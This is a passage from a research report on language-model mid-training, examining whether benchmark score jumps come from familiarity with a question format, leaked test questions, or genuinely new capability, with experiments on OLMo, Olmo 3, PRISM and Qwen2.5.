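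The adjustment can still do more than teach format. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails, the correct answer is its most common one, and the reward makes the model produce it more reliably. Part of the gap between models that disappears after the adjustment may therefore be a difference in reliability. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because models scored nearly the same on both halves of MATH500 when Wang and Heckel used only one half for the adjustment.

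One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after the adjustment. It was trained on reasoning written by a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel conclude that this kind of training can produce lasting improvements. Mid-training data often comes from stronger models too. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o wrote problems and solutions, and a Qwen model reworked millions of others. But the experiment started with a model that already specialised in mathematics, so it doesn't show how much a general model gains when it is first trained on a large amount of such data.

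Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended shared fine-tuning to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They describe the adjusted score as a measure of a model's potential, and accept that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready to use. On this view, a jump in the direct score can be valuable even if potential hardly changes, because users don't have to fine-tune the model themselves.

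### The same problems in code and in prose

An experiment by Walsh and colleagues shows how much the form of the training data can matter. They started with TinyGSM, 11 million synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K with answers in Python code. They kept the answers that ran correctly and consisted only of variable assignments, and added the resulting number to each line. Then they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite the problems and answers as prose, and ran one microanneal on the code version and another on the prose version.

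| Training data | Total tokens | GSM\* | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | 28.5 | 59.8 |
| Problems with annotated code | 3.17 billion | 25.0 | 60.4 |
| Problems rewritten as prose | 6.40 billion | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| Two copies of the prose version | 12.6 billion | 70.0 | 62.1 |

The fall from 28.5 to 25.0 is seven questions out of 200, so the code may have had no effect. The difference between code and prose is 81 questions, far too many to be due to chance. Seeing the problems and their correct answers raised the score only when they were in a form close to what the model had to produce in the test.

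The model trained on code may have begun to answer in code, which a scoring program that looks for a number in prose would mark wrong. Or it may have learned to plan a calculation in Python without being able to do the arithmetic itself, although the annotations gave the result of each line. In either case, it could have acquired a skill that its GSM8K score did not reflect. Walsh and colleagues don't report what the wrong answers looked like. Running any code the model produced would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

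But rewriting the code as prose changed more than the format. Prose can explain what each number stands for and why the next step follows, where a line of code may only multiply two variables. A model that was good at mathematics wrote those explanations, so they may have added reasoning that the original answers lacked. The prose run also had nearly twice as many mathematical tokens. A fairer test would have added equally detailed explanations to the code, or rewritten it as prose without adding any steps.

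OLMo 2's full-length trials provide evidence for and against familiarity. Instruction data without mathematics added 17.5 points on GSM\*, even though the team had removed texts from Flan that overlapped with the training or test questions of its benchmarks, including GSM8K. Practice in answering questions is a natural explanation for the gain, which equals about 40% of the final model's jump on GSM8K. That figure is only a rough guide to how much the format contributed, because instruction data can also teach a model to reason in steps.

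Mathematics alone added 23.5 points, but mathematics and instructions together added only 18. Dilution doesn't explain the result, because each type's share was only slightly smaller in the combined mix than in its separate mix, and a ceiling doesn't either, because later runs scored above 70. The result suggests that both kinds of data corrected much the same weakness. But most of the mathematics in these trials was ordinary mathematical text rather than questions with answers, so the shared benefit was probably broader than familiarity with the format. The test sample was small, so chance may also have contributed.

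Some evidence also suggests that format is not the whole explanation. The web mix that left GSM\* unchanged included about 1.5 million tokens of GSM8K's own training problems, which have the same format as the test. If the model had only needed to see the format, these problems might have been enough, especially because few-shot prompts already show it how to answer. But they may have been too diluted to have an effect, since Meta's smaller Llama 3 model did improve when its annealing data included such problems.

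### Science pages rewritten as questions

*Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, from Stanford's Marin project, tests how rewritten text affects performance on knowledge questions. The team annealed a checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model on several mixes of 50 billion tokens. The control used only general web text. In other runs, 30% of the mix was web text that a classifier had selected for its relevance to MMLU's science subjects. That text was either left in its original form, rewritten as questions and answers, or split evenly between the two.

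The two mixes with rewritten text did best on the science part of MMLU, about two points above the control. The control had no extra science text, so if the unrewritten pages helped at all, part of the gain came from the subject matter rather than the rewriting. The gain is also small for a comparison of single runs.

The team also trained for 100 billion tokens with 40% science text in its original form. This run scored about the same as a 50-billion-token run with rewritten text, although it used 40 billion tokens of science text and the shorter run used only 15 billion. The team concluded that rewriting reduced the amount of specialised text needed by a factor of 2.6. The longer run also had more web text and a slower decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Raising the share of science text from 30% to 40% improved the score only slightly, so increasing the quantity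 alone wasn't very effective either.

Mixes in which Flan made up 15% of the text did worse on the science questions, on average, than those without it, so the model didn't lack general practice with questions and answers. Rewriting may have helped because it stated scientific facts in a form that the model could later use to answer questions, or because the rewriting model left out irrelevant text. Either effect would go beyond familiarity with the question format, but this gain was tiny compared with the one from rewriting TinyGSM.

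### Learning the same fact for different questions

Experiments on individual facts show that a model can learn a fact long before it can use it in every kind of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France. It used six types of question for each fact, with ten wordings of each type. A fact counted as learned for one type of question when the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. The table shows when the model first reached this level on at least a quarter of the facts.

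| Type of question | First checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Completing a plain sentence | 70,000 steps |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 steps |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 steps |
| Choosing the right answer from four | 99,000 steps |
| Choosing the wrong answer from two | 868,000 steps |
| Judging a statement true or false | After mid-training and context extension |

The main pretraining stage lasted about 1.4 million steps. The model could complete "The capital city of France is" after roughly 5% of that stage, but it still couldn't reliably judge such statements true or false when the stage ended. It could do so only after the long-context stage. A true-or-false benchmark could therefore show a late jump on facts the model had been able to state for most of its training.

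Elhelo and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the model's answers depended on the type of question alone. This share fell from 60% at the end of pretraining to 36% after mid-training, and to 12% after the long-context stage. Over mid-training, the share that depended on which fact they asked about rose only from 10% to 13%. Mid-training thus made the model's performance more even across question types, as one would expect if it taught familiarity with them. The learning rate fell during the same stage, so the curated data may not explain all of the change. The share that depended on how the same question was worded rose from 19% to 39%.

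A model that had learned a new type of question couldn't always answer it using facts it already knew. In 47.9% of the cases Elhelo and colleagues could test, the model failed on a fact even though it could already retrieve that fact in another way and was generally competent at that type of question. The figure for the 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. Facts the model could recall freely often carried over to other types of question, but facts it could only recognise among given options did so much less often, except to true-or-false questions. A higher multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recall more facts.

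The failures may reflect how models store facts. In a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, the team searched for small sets of components that the model needed for one fact in one question type. For facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on that fact in that question type by 29–89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other question types, and on other facts, by at most 8%. If facts are partly tied to question type, practice with a new type may have to make each fact available separately. Such a gain would count as familiarity in a benchmark comparison, although the model would have learned much more than where to put its answer letter.

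## How much of the jump is leaked test questions?

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain most of OLMo 2's jump in grade-school mathematics, because the model also improved by at least 22 points on altered versions of the questions. Leakage more plausibly explains smaller gains, and some scores of recent models that can recite whole test questions from memory. Leakage differs from familiarity with a question format, because a model can give a memorised answer without being able to solve other questions of the same kind.

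### From copied questions to general practice

Late-stage data can resemble a test more or less closely. The table runs from the closest match to the loosest.

| Relation to the test | Examples |
|---|---|
| Exact test questions | Complete test splits in some datasets that the Olmo 3 team considered |
| Test questions, reworded or translated | Questions from GPQA, the expert-level science test, in Soofi S's data |
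| The training split, copied or reworded | GSM8K's training problems in OLMo 2; reworded training splits of 25 benchmarks in Soofi S |
| New problems based on the training split | GSM8K training problems with changed numbers in OLMo 2; 100 new problems for each MATH training problem in Olmo 3 |
| General practice in the subject | Rewritten mathematical web pages in Olmo 3 |

Only the first two rows are contamination. The next two are forms of training on the test task.

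Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify reworded questions by whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. If so, they count it as direct contamination, even when the text is a paraphrase or a translation. They put new problems that follow a familiar pattern in a separate category, because keeping the test set secret does not guard against them. To check for the effect of familiar patterns, they advise developers to choose harmless changes before testing, such as new names and numbers, and to report scores on both the original and changed questions.

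Data can also end up closer to the test than its developers intended. For example, some of Olmo 3's roughly 750,000 new problems based on MATH could closely match a test problem by chance.

### How developers search for copied questions

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by comparing n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. They discard any document that shares enough n-grams with a test question. This finds copies but misses paraphrases. For example, "Tom has 3 boxes of 12 eggs. How many eggs does he have?" and "Each of Tom's 3 boxes holds a dozen eggs. What is the total?" have the same answer but no three-word sequence in common. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which n-gram filters missed rephrased test questions, and training on those questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to GPT-4's level.

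Ettinger and colleagues built a newer tool, called decon, to clean Olmo 3's mid-training data. It takes n-grams from a document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark text. When it finds a match, it checks the neighbouring n-grams in both directions until too many fail to match. It then measures the overlap with the benchmark question as

O = Σ idf(x) / Σ idf(y),

where the first sum covers the distinct n-grams that the passage and the question share, and the second covers all the distinct n-grams in the question. The weight idf is larger for rarer n-grams, so a distinctive phrase counts for more than a common one. If the benchmark also supplies answers, the question normally contributes 75% of the final score and the answer 25%. Short texts need a closer match before the tool flags them.

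The tool's first version failed on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP. The team fixed this by comparing questions, answers and passages separately. The tool can match text despite small edits, but it compares only wording, so it can miss a thorough paraphrase.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that paraphrases of test questions, or "semantic duplicates", were widespread in Olmo 3's training data, despite the developers' efforts to remove them. Fine-tuning models on a realistic number of duplicates raised accuracy on both the duplicated questions and others from the same benchmark. In controlled experiments, duplicates raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat. Duplicates of questions from MBPP, a test of short Python programs, also raised scores on HumanEval, another programming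 test.

The MBPP result suggests that even leaked questions can teach a skill that carries over to another test. The MuSR gain was confined to one benchmark, so it probably reflects habits suited to that benchmark's questions. In both cases the researchers fine-tuned the models directly on the duplicates, so the same text might have a much smaller effect as a small part of a mid-training mix.

### What cleaning did to Olmo 3's scores

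Much of the copied text came from existing public datasets, especially Flan and Nemotron. Flan consists of benchmark questions put into templates. Some of those questions come from validation splits, which developers often use for testing when a benchmark's official test answers are secret, as with DROP. Ettinger and colleagues found many complete validation or test splits.

They trained the same model on 100 billion tokens of the mix before and after cleaning. Cleaning substantially lowered the scores on DROP, MATH and SQuAD. It didn't change the scores on LeetCode programming problems, which the model could hardly solve either way, or on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, where the model was already close to the maximum.

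The model did better on GSM8K after cleaning, even though the tool had found the complete benchmark in the original data. Marin's developers had seen the same pattern and attributed it to a mismatch between the formats of the leaked questions and the test. This agrees with the OLMo 2 experiment in which correct solutions to word problems didn't help when they were written in Python. A leak may have little effect if the model can't easily connect the text it has memorised with the prompt.

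The lower scores on the other benchmarks reflect the loss of legitimate training data as well as leaked questions. The team removed every split of every benchmark, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP, because some of its own tests used training questions to get a larger sample. A third run that removed only the questions used for testing could have separated the two effects.

Olmo 3's published jump came after this cleaning. Between the third and fifth rounds of candidate mixes, the mathematics average rose from 48.7 to 57.1 and the code average from 24.4 to 27.7, even though only the fifth mix had been cleaned. The copies that decon could detect did not contribute to the final scores, but the duplicates it missed may have.

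### A leak with no sudden jump

Soofi S shows that test questions can enter late-stage data without causing a sudden rise in scores. Droste and colleagues included reworded training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German, as about 0.05% of the annealing mix. Shortly after the release, members of the public found that the dataset also contained reworded questions from GPQA's evaluation set, some machine-translated into German.

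The test questions leaked because GPQA's only split, the test set, is named "train" by default on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it. The developers' software selected splits by name, so it took the whole test as training data. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, but the team had not reported scores on those.

During annealing, the score on GPQA-Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. This 11.1-point gain looked ordinary next to those of 18.3 on HumanEval and 9.0 on MMLU's science and technology subjects. Droste and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't have recognised the leak from the scores. They removed GPQA from their results and now check each dataset against a list of its true training splits. They also added an n-gram search, but that alone might not have caught these paraphrases.

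The timing and shape of a rise are weak evidence for or against leakage. A few reworded questions in a large mix can raise a score slowly, and a sudden jump can come from legitimate practice or a lower learning rate. The leak was discovered because the developers had published the data.

### Base models that recite the test

When developers keep their training data private, researchers can only look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, did this for four public base models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. It uses "benchleaking" for the presence of test questions in training data, and "benchmaxxing" for tuning a model to a benchmark without those questions.

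The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but didn't let it stop after the answer. A base model will then usually write more questions in the same style. If it has memorised the test, those may be the real test questions. After answering the first question in GSM8K's test split, ERNIE wrote out the next ones in order, with their worked solutions. On HumanEval, both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a problem, including a spelling mistake in the original.

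The researchers compared each generated item with the rest of the benchmark, leaving out anything already in the prompt. They counted a match only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but didn't count paraphrases or equivalent answers. For GSM8K, the model had to reproduce the question and the final number, but not the reasoning. For HumanEval, it had to reproduce the entire reference program.

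| Share of test questions recited | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These matches are strong evidence of a leak, because a model is very unlikely to produce a complete test question and its answer by chance. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can predict the other. All four models reproduced 13–14% of that test.

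A low rate doesn't show that the training data was clean. For example, HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with different reference programs, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its questions but met the strict rule for only 6.1%. A model may also have memorised a question that this prompt doesn't bring out.

The study also looked for signs of leakage in post-training. In 9 of 63 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated hidden grading rules that weren't in its instructions. Its predecessor did so in one. This evidence is less direct because an automatic judge identified the rules. It also concerns a later stage than mid-training.

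### Why the adjusted score is too low

The researchers estimated how much each score depends on leaked questions by recalculating it with every recited question marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. On average over 20 benchmarks, DeepSeek's score fell by 1.5 points, Hy3's by 1.3, MiMo's by 5.0 and ERNIE's by 16.6, which moved ERNIE from first place among the four to last.

The largest score changes are easy to misread because the adjustment marks correct answers to recited questions as wrong. ERNIE originally answered 1,203 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly, or 91.21%. It had recited about 1,057 of the questions and answered 976 of those correctly. Marking those 976 answers wrong leaves 227 correct out of 1,319, or 17.21%.

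The adjustment treats every recited question as one the model couldn't have solved by itself, so ERNIE may be able to solve more than 17% of grade-school word problems. Its accuracy on the questions it didn't recite is a better indication, and can be calculated from the published scores and leak rates.

| Benchmark | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the rest |
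|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 87% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |

If the remaining GSM8K questions were new to ERNIE and as hard as the leaked ones, it would have scored about 87 without the leak, and the leak would have added about 4 points. On GPQA, it would have scored about 50, close to the other three models' scores of 48 to 51, and the leak would have added about 9 points.

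These estimates could be too high, because ERNIE may have memorised some questions without reciting them. Its true GSM8K score is probably between 17 and 87, and closer to 87 if the test found most of the leaked questions. ERNIE also scored highest of the four on MATH500, at 74.6, and recited none of it under the strict rule. This suggests real mathematical ability, though it doesn't rule out an undetected leak.

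The study tested only the finished base models, so it can't show when the questions entered the training data. Mid-training is a plausible stage, since models memorise most strongly near the end of training, but the questions could also have come from web pages or code repositories in the main pretraining data. Running the same test on a checkpoint from just before mid-training would help settle this.

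### The dispute over Qwen2.5 and MATH500

In 2025, several teams found that reinforcement learning improved the MATH500 scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Llama models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the questions were already in Qwen2.5's training data, and that training with meaningless rewards helped it recall them.

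When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none exactly and answered only 2% correctly.

Comparing two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, gives similar evidence. Given the same 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of those from 2025. The competition hadn't changed, but Alibaba released the model before the 2025 problems existed.

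One objection is that a strong mathematics model may be good at guessing how a truncated problem continues. *Benchleaking* makes the related criticism that the prompt already contains part of the question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the experiment and considered this objection. Qwen2.5-32B answered 60.0% of truncated MATH500 problems but only 3.3% of those from AIME 2025. The Qwen models also had no consistent advantage on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, so general skill at completing text doesn't explain their results.

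The low rate of correct answers on AIME is weak evidence by itself, because AIME problems are much harder than most MATH problems. The word-for-word completions are stronger evidence. Together, the two results make a leak of MATH500 very likely, but we can't tell from them how many of the problems Qwen could have solved without the leak.

The claim about meaningless rewards is less certain. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated long arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards improved its accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. They concluded that the earlier gains had depended on leaked questions. However, these expressions are very different from competition problems, so random rewards could have failed on them for other reasons. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH500 came from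 adapting to the prompt format.

Mid-training seems to have strengthened memorisation of the MATH500 problems in Qwen models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems exactly, while the mathematics version, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematical text, completed 54.6%. The further training may have included the questions again, or made the model better at retrieving text it had already seen.

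Test questions could also leak indirectly. A Qwen model that has memorised them could reproduce them in the late-stage mathematics training data it rewrites for other developers, such as the Allen Institute. Decon should catch exact copies but could miss reworded ones.

### New questions and altered ones

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on questions that were not available during training. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new word problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the strongest showed little or no drop. A lower score could come from leaked questions, too much practice on GSM8K's style, or small differences in difficulty between the two sets.

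GSM-Symbolic, a paper by Apple researchers, turns GSM8K's test questions into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. Models often did worse when these details changed or when the researchers added an irrelevant statement. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns, which can happen even if no test questions leaked. Critics of the original study pointed out that larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so lower scores don't prove that a model had memorised the questions.

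Comparing several models on the same altered questions helps to allow for their difficulty. Ettinger and colleagues tested finished base models on both benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.1 | 38.8 | 28.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 75.5 | 48.6 | 26.9 |
| Marin 8B | 60.9 | 33.6 | 27.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 48.2 | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 35.1 | 21.3 |
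| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9 | 56.2 | 23.7 |

Every model scored at least 21 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Most of that drop therefore reflects harder questions, since GSM-Symbolic includes versions with extra steps. OLMo 2's lead over Llama also shrank, from 10.7 points to 3.7. Leakage could explain this, but OLMo 2 was also trained on GSM8K's training problems, which Llama's annealing data left out, and that could have had the same effect.

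The published averages also suggest that OLMo 2 7B gained at least 22 points on GSM-Symbolic during mid-training. Before mid-training, it averaged 12.7 across GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and MATH, and scored 5.6 on MATH, so its GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic scores added up to 3 × 12.7 − 5.6, or 32.5. If it did no better on the altered questions than on the originals, as is true of every model in the table, its GSM-Symbolic score was at most half of that, about 16. After mid-training, it scored 38.8. The same calculation gives a gain of at least 22 points for K2 V2, the 70-billion-parameter model.

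Memorised final answers can't explain gains on altered questions, because those questions have different answers. A model could still benefit from a leak if it had memorised the steps of a solution and applied them to the new numbers, but that would require some ability to calculate and to recognise which solution fits.

### Which jumps could be leaks?

The size of a jump shows how extensive a leak would need to be to explain it. Suppose a model answers a share p of a test correctly, and then memorises the answers to a share f of the questions, chosen without regard to difficulty. Its score rises by

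f × (1 − p),

because memorising an answer helps only when the model would otherwise have been wrong. To explain OLMo 2 7B's rise from 24.1 to 67.5 on GSM8K, f would have to be 57%, or about 750 of the 1,319 questions. A leak that large would be hard to overlook in public data. Olmo 3's developers found the whole benchmark in their own candidate mix, and it didn't raise the score. Leakage is therefore a poor explanation for this jump.

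On MMLU, the 7B model gained only 3.9 points, from 59.8. A leak of about 10% of the questions would be enough to explain that. There is no evidence of such a leak, and the lower learning rate accounts for much of the gain. But small gains are much harder to distinguish from leakage than large ones.

OLMo 2's 20-point rise on DROP is more suspect, because its late mix included Flan and the first version of decon had trouble with DROP. The team had filtered Flan for overlapping text, but a filter can miss questions in an unusual format. Flan is still an unlikely cause, because in the team's trial runs the gain on the test group that includes DROP came from mathematics data and hardly at all from instruction data.

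Leaked questions may explain part of Olmo 3's rise on MATH. Removing copied text lowered the score, and some paraphrases remained in the training data. But the cleaned mix also contained hundreds of thousands of problems based on MATH's training split, which could explain a large gain without any leaked questions.

Leakage could, however, explain Soofi S's entire gain on GPQA-Diamond. Its training data included reworded versions of the test, and it would have needed to memorise the answers to only about 16% of the questions to gain 11.1 points from a starting score of 32.3. The developers would have to repeat the annealing stage without the reworded questions to find out how much of the gain came from leakage.

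## How much of the jump is new capability?

Mid-training can let a model solve problems that it almost never solved before. The clearest evidence comes from competition mathematics. In grade-school mathematics, much of the jump is probably more reliable use of skills the model already had.

No experiment can prove that a capability is new, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt or light adaptation. But researchers can give the earlier checkpoint better prompts, many attempts at each problem or a little fine-tuning, and see whether it catches up. They can also check whether the gain extends to tasks the developers didn't target, and whether it lasts through post-training.

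### Mathematics that developers did not model on the test

If mid-training mainly taught models what a benchmark looks like, the data closest to the benchmark should help most. Ettinger and colleagues tested mathematics sources for Olmo 3 in separate microanneals and measured each gain relative to the checkpoint before the run.

| Source | How developers made it | Mathematics tokens | MATH | GSM8K |
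|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMATH | New problems modelled on MATH's training split | 1.1 billion | +13.2 | +13.9 |
| CraneMath | Web pages rewritten by Qwen3 | At most 5.6 billion | +18.5 | +27.4 |
| SwallowMath | The same collection of pages, rewritten by Llama models | 3.6 billion | +16.0 | +24.5 |
| MegaMatt | Other web pages, rewritten by Qwen3 | At most 3.9 billion | +8.0 | +13.0 |
| OLMo 2's mathematics | Data chosen by its effect on GSM8K | 5 billion | +10.4 | +38.2 |

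CraneMath was not seeded from MATH, yet it raised the MATH score 5.3 points more than TinyMATH did. TinyMATH also helped as much on GSM8K as on MATH, the benchmark it came from. Both results suggest that the model learned mathematics useful on more than one test.

However, the comparison used more CraneMath tokens than TinyMATH tokens, possibly up to five times as many, and TinyMATH raised MATH scores more per token. A larger set of TinyMATH problems might have matched CraneMath, although OLMo 2's microanneals suggest that extra data of the same kind soon stops helping.

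Qwen3 did the rewriting, so it may also have reproduced test problems in the text if it had memorised them. SwallowMath makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, because Llama 3.1 8B showed little sign of having memorised MATH500 and the pages that Llama models rewrote were nearly as effective. The original web pages could still contain well-known competition problems. Rewriting also turns loose text into clear worked explanations, so these results do more to rule out similarity to the test as the cause of the gain than to rule out familiarity with worked solutions.

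OLMo 2's math scores show the opposite pattern. With the three rewritten web sources, GSM8K rose about one and a half times as much as MATH. OLMo 2 gained 10.4 points on MATH, so at that ratio it would have gained 15 to 17 points on GSM8K, but it gained 38.2. By this rough estimate, more than half of the GSM8K gain was specific to grade-school word problems. That part could still include a real skill, such as reliable arithmetic.

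### Large gains on seven finished models

*PRISM*, a study from IBM, trained seven public base models on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and conversations, including long worked solutions. In the table, the mathematics score is the average of MATH500 and two years of AIME, the code score is the average of two programming benchmarks, and the science score is from GPQA-Diamond.

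| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
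| Mistral Small 24B | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

The paper summarises the gains as 15 to 40 points in mathematics, 5 to 12 in code and 6 to 13 in science. The science range fits only the three Granite models. Llama and the two Mistral models hardly improved or got slightly worse. Nemotron-H gained 28 points, but it started at 4.2 on a test where random guessing scores 25, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

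A falling learning rate probably didn't cause these gains, at least for Llama 3.1, because Meta had already annealed that model. Leaked benchmark questions are harder to rule out, because the team describes filtering the data for quality and removing duplicates but mentions no search for benchmark questions, and MATH problems are common on the web.

The best check on leakage is AIME 2026, which appeared after all training had finished. At the start of reinforcement learning, Granite-3.3 scored about 33% on it and Mistral Small about 30%, close to the 27% to 37% that the mid-trained models scored on the two earlier competitions. If leaked AIME problems had produced much of the gain, the models should have done clearly worse on the new ones. The paper gives no AIME 2026 score for the original base models, but both had scored below 1% on the earlier competitions.

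*PRISM* also found that mid-training changed over 90% of the weights by more than 1%, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of them by that much. The training settings could explain much of this difference, because mid-training used a hundred times the learning rate and 25 times as many steps. The amount of change is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. Mid-training moved Granite-3.3's weights almost equally far with and without science data, but the model scored 29.1 on the science test with that data and 19.0 without it.

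### What the base models could do in 64 attempts

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already has some ability to solve it. Researchers look for such hidden ability with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If mid-training raises the score on single attempts but leaves pass@128 unchanged, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without letting it solve new ones.

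The measure can overstate or understate a model's ability. Random guessing on a four-option question is almost certain to produce at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. Too few attempts can hide a real ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row.

*PRISM* allows a version of this test on AIME because it averages accuracy over 64 attempts at each problem. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so a score covers 1,920 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 0.05% on AIME 2024, which is one correct answer, so it solved only one of the 30 problems in 64 attempts at each. After mid-training, it scored 16.5%, so it must have solved at least five different problems. Solving four problems on every attempt and no others would give a score of only 13.3%.

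| Model and competition | Most problems the base model could have solved | Fewest the mid-trained model could have solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2025 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B, AIME 2024 | 0 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B, AIME 2025 | 2 | 8 |
| Granite-3.3 8B, AIME 2024 | 9 | 12 |
| Granite-3.3 8B, AIME 2025 | 6 | 9 |

In all six cases, the mid-trained model solved problems that the base model had failed 64 times. Greater reliability can't plausibly explain the difference for Llama and Mistral 7B, because neither base model did clearly better than random guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would be right about twice in 1,920 attempts. The same calculation is inconclusive for Mistral Small, because its 14 or 15 correct answers could all have come from different problems.

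Solving problems that the base model failed in all 64 attempts is stronger evidence of new capability than a rise in average score, but it depends on the prompt. A base model can fail all 64 times just because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request for a full solution.

### Better prompts for the earlier checkpoint

The prompt clearly mattered for some of these models. Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 6.5 on MATH500, but the same model scored 19.2 on MATH in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. A further gain of about half that difference would still leave it far below the 73.5 it reached after mid-training.

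*PRISM* includes a second test that prompts models to reason step by step on 200 of the MATH500 problems. This test cuts off answers after 7,680 tokens, while the standard test allows about 32,000.

| Model | Standard test, before and after mid-training | Step-by-step test, before and after mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 26.1 → 81.1 | 16.9 → 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 73.5 | 2.6 → 43.1 |
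| Nemotron-H 8B | 49.5 → 76.6 | 66.6 → 61.6 |

Mid-training raised Nemotron-H's score by 27 points on the standard test but lowered it by 5 on the second. The base model could already solve about two-thirds of the problems, which the standard test hadn't shown. The mid-trained model may have lost points on the second test because its longer solutions sometimes hit the length limit. Comparing each version's better result gives a gain of 10 points. This figure is rough because the two tests used different sets of problems, but it suggests that most of the apparent jump came from ability the base model already had.

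For Granite and Llama, the new prompt didn't help the base models. Their typical answers were only 120 and 158 tokens long before mid-training, even when the prompt asked for steps, and 2,254 and 1,052 tokens long afterwards. The base models may have been unable to produce a long solution, or may have needed worked examples to show them what was wanted. The study didn't try a range of prompts, so its results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

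Fine-tuning is a stronger way to bring out a model's latent ability, but fine-tuning on many examples, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for GSM8K, can also teach the model mathematics it didn't know. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples would test latent ability better.

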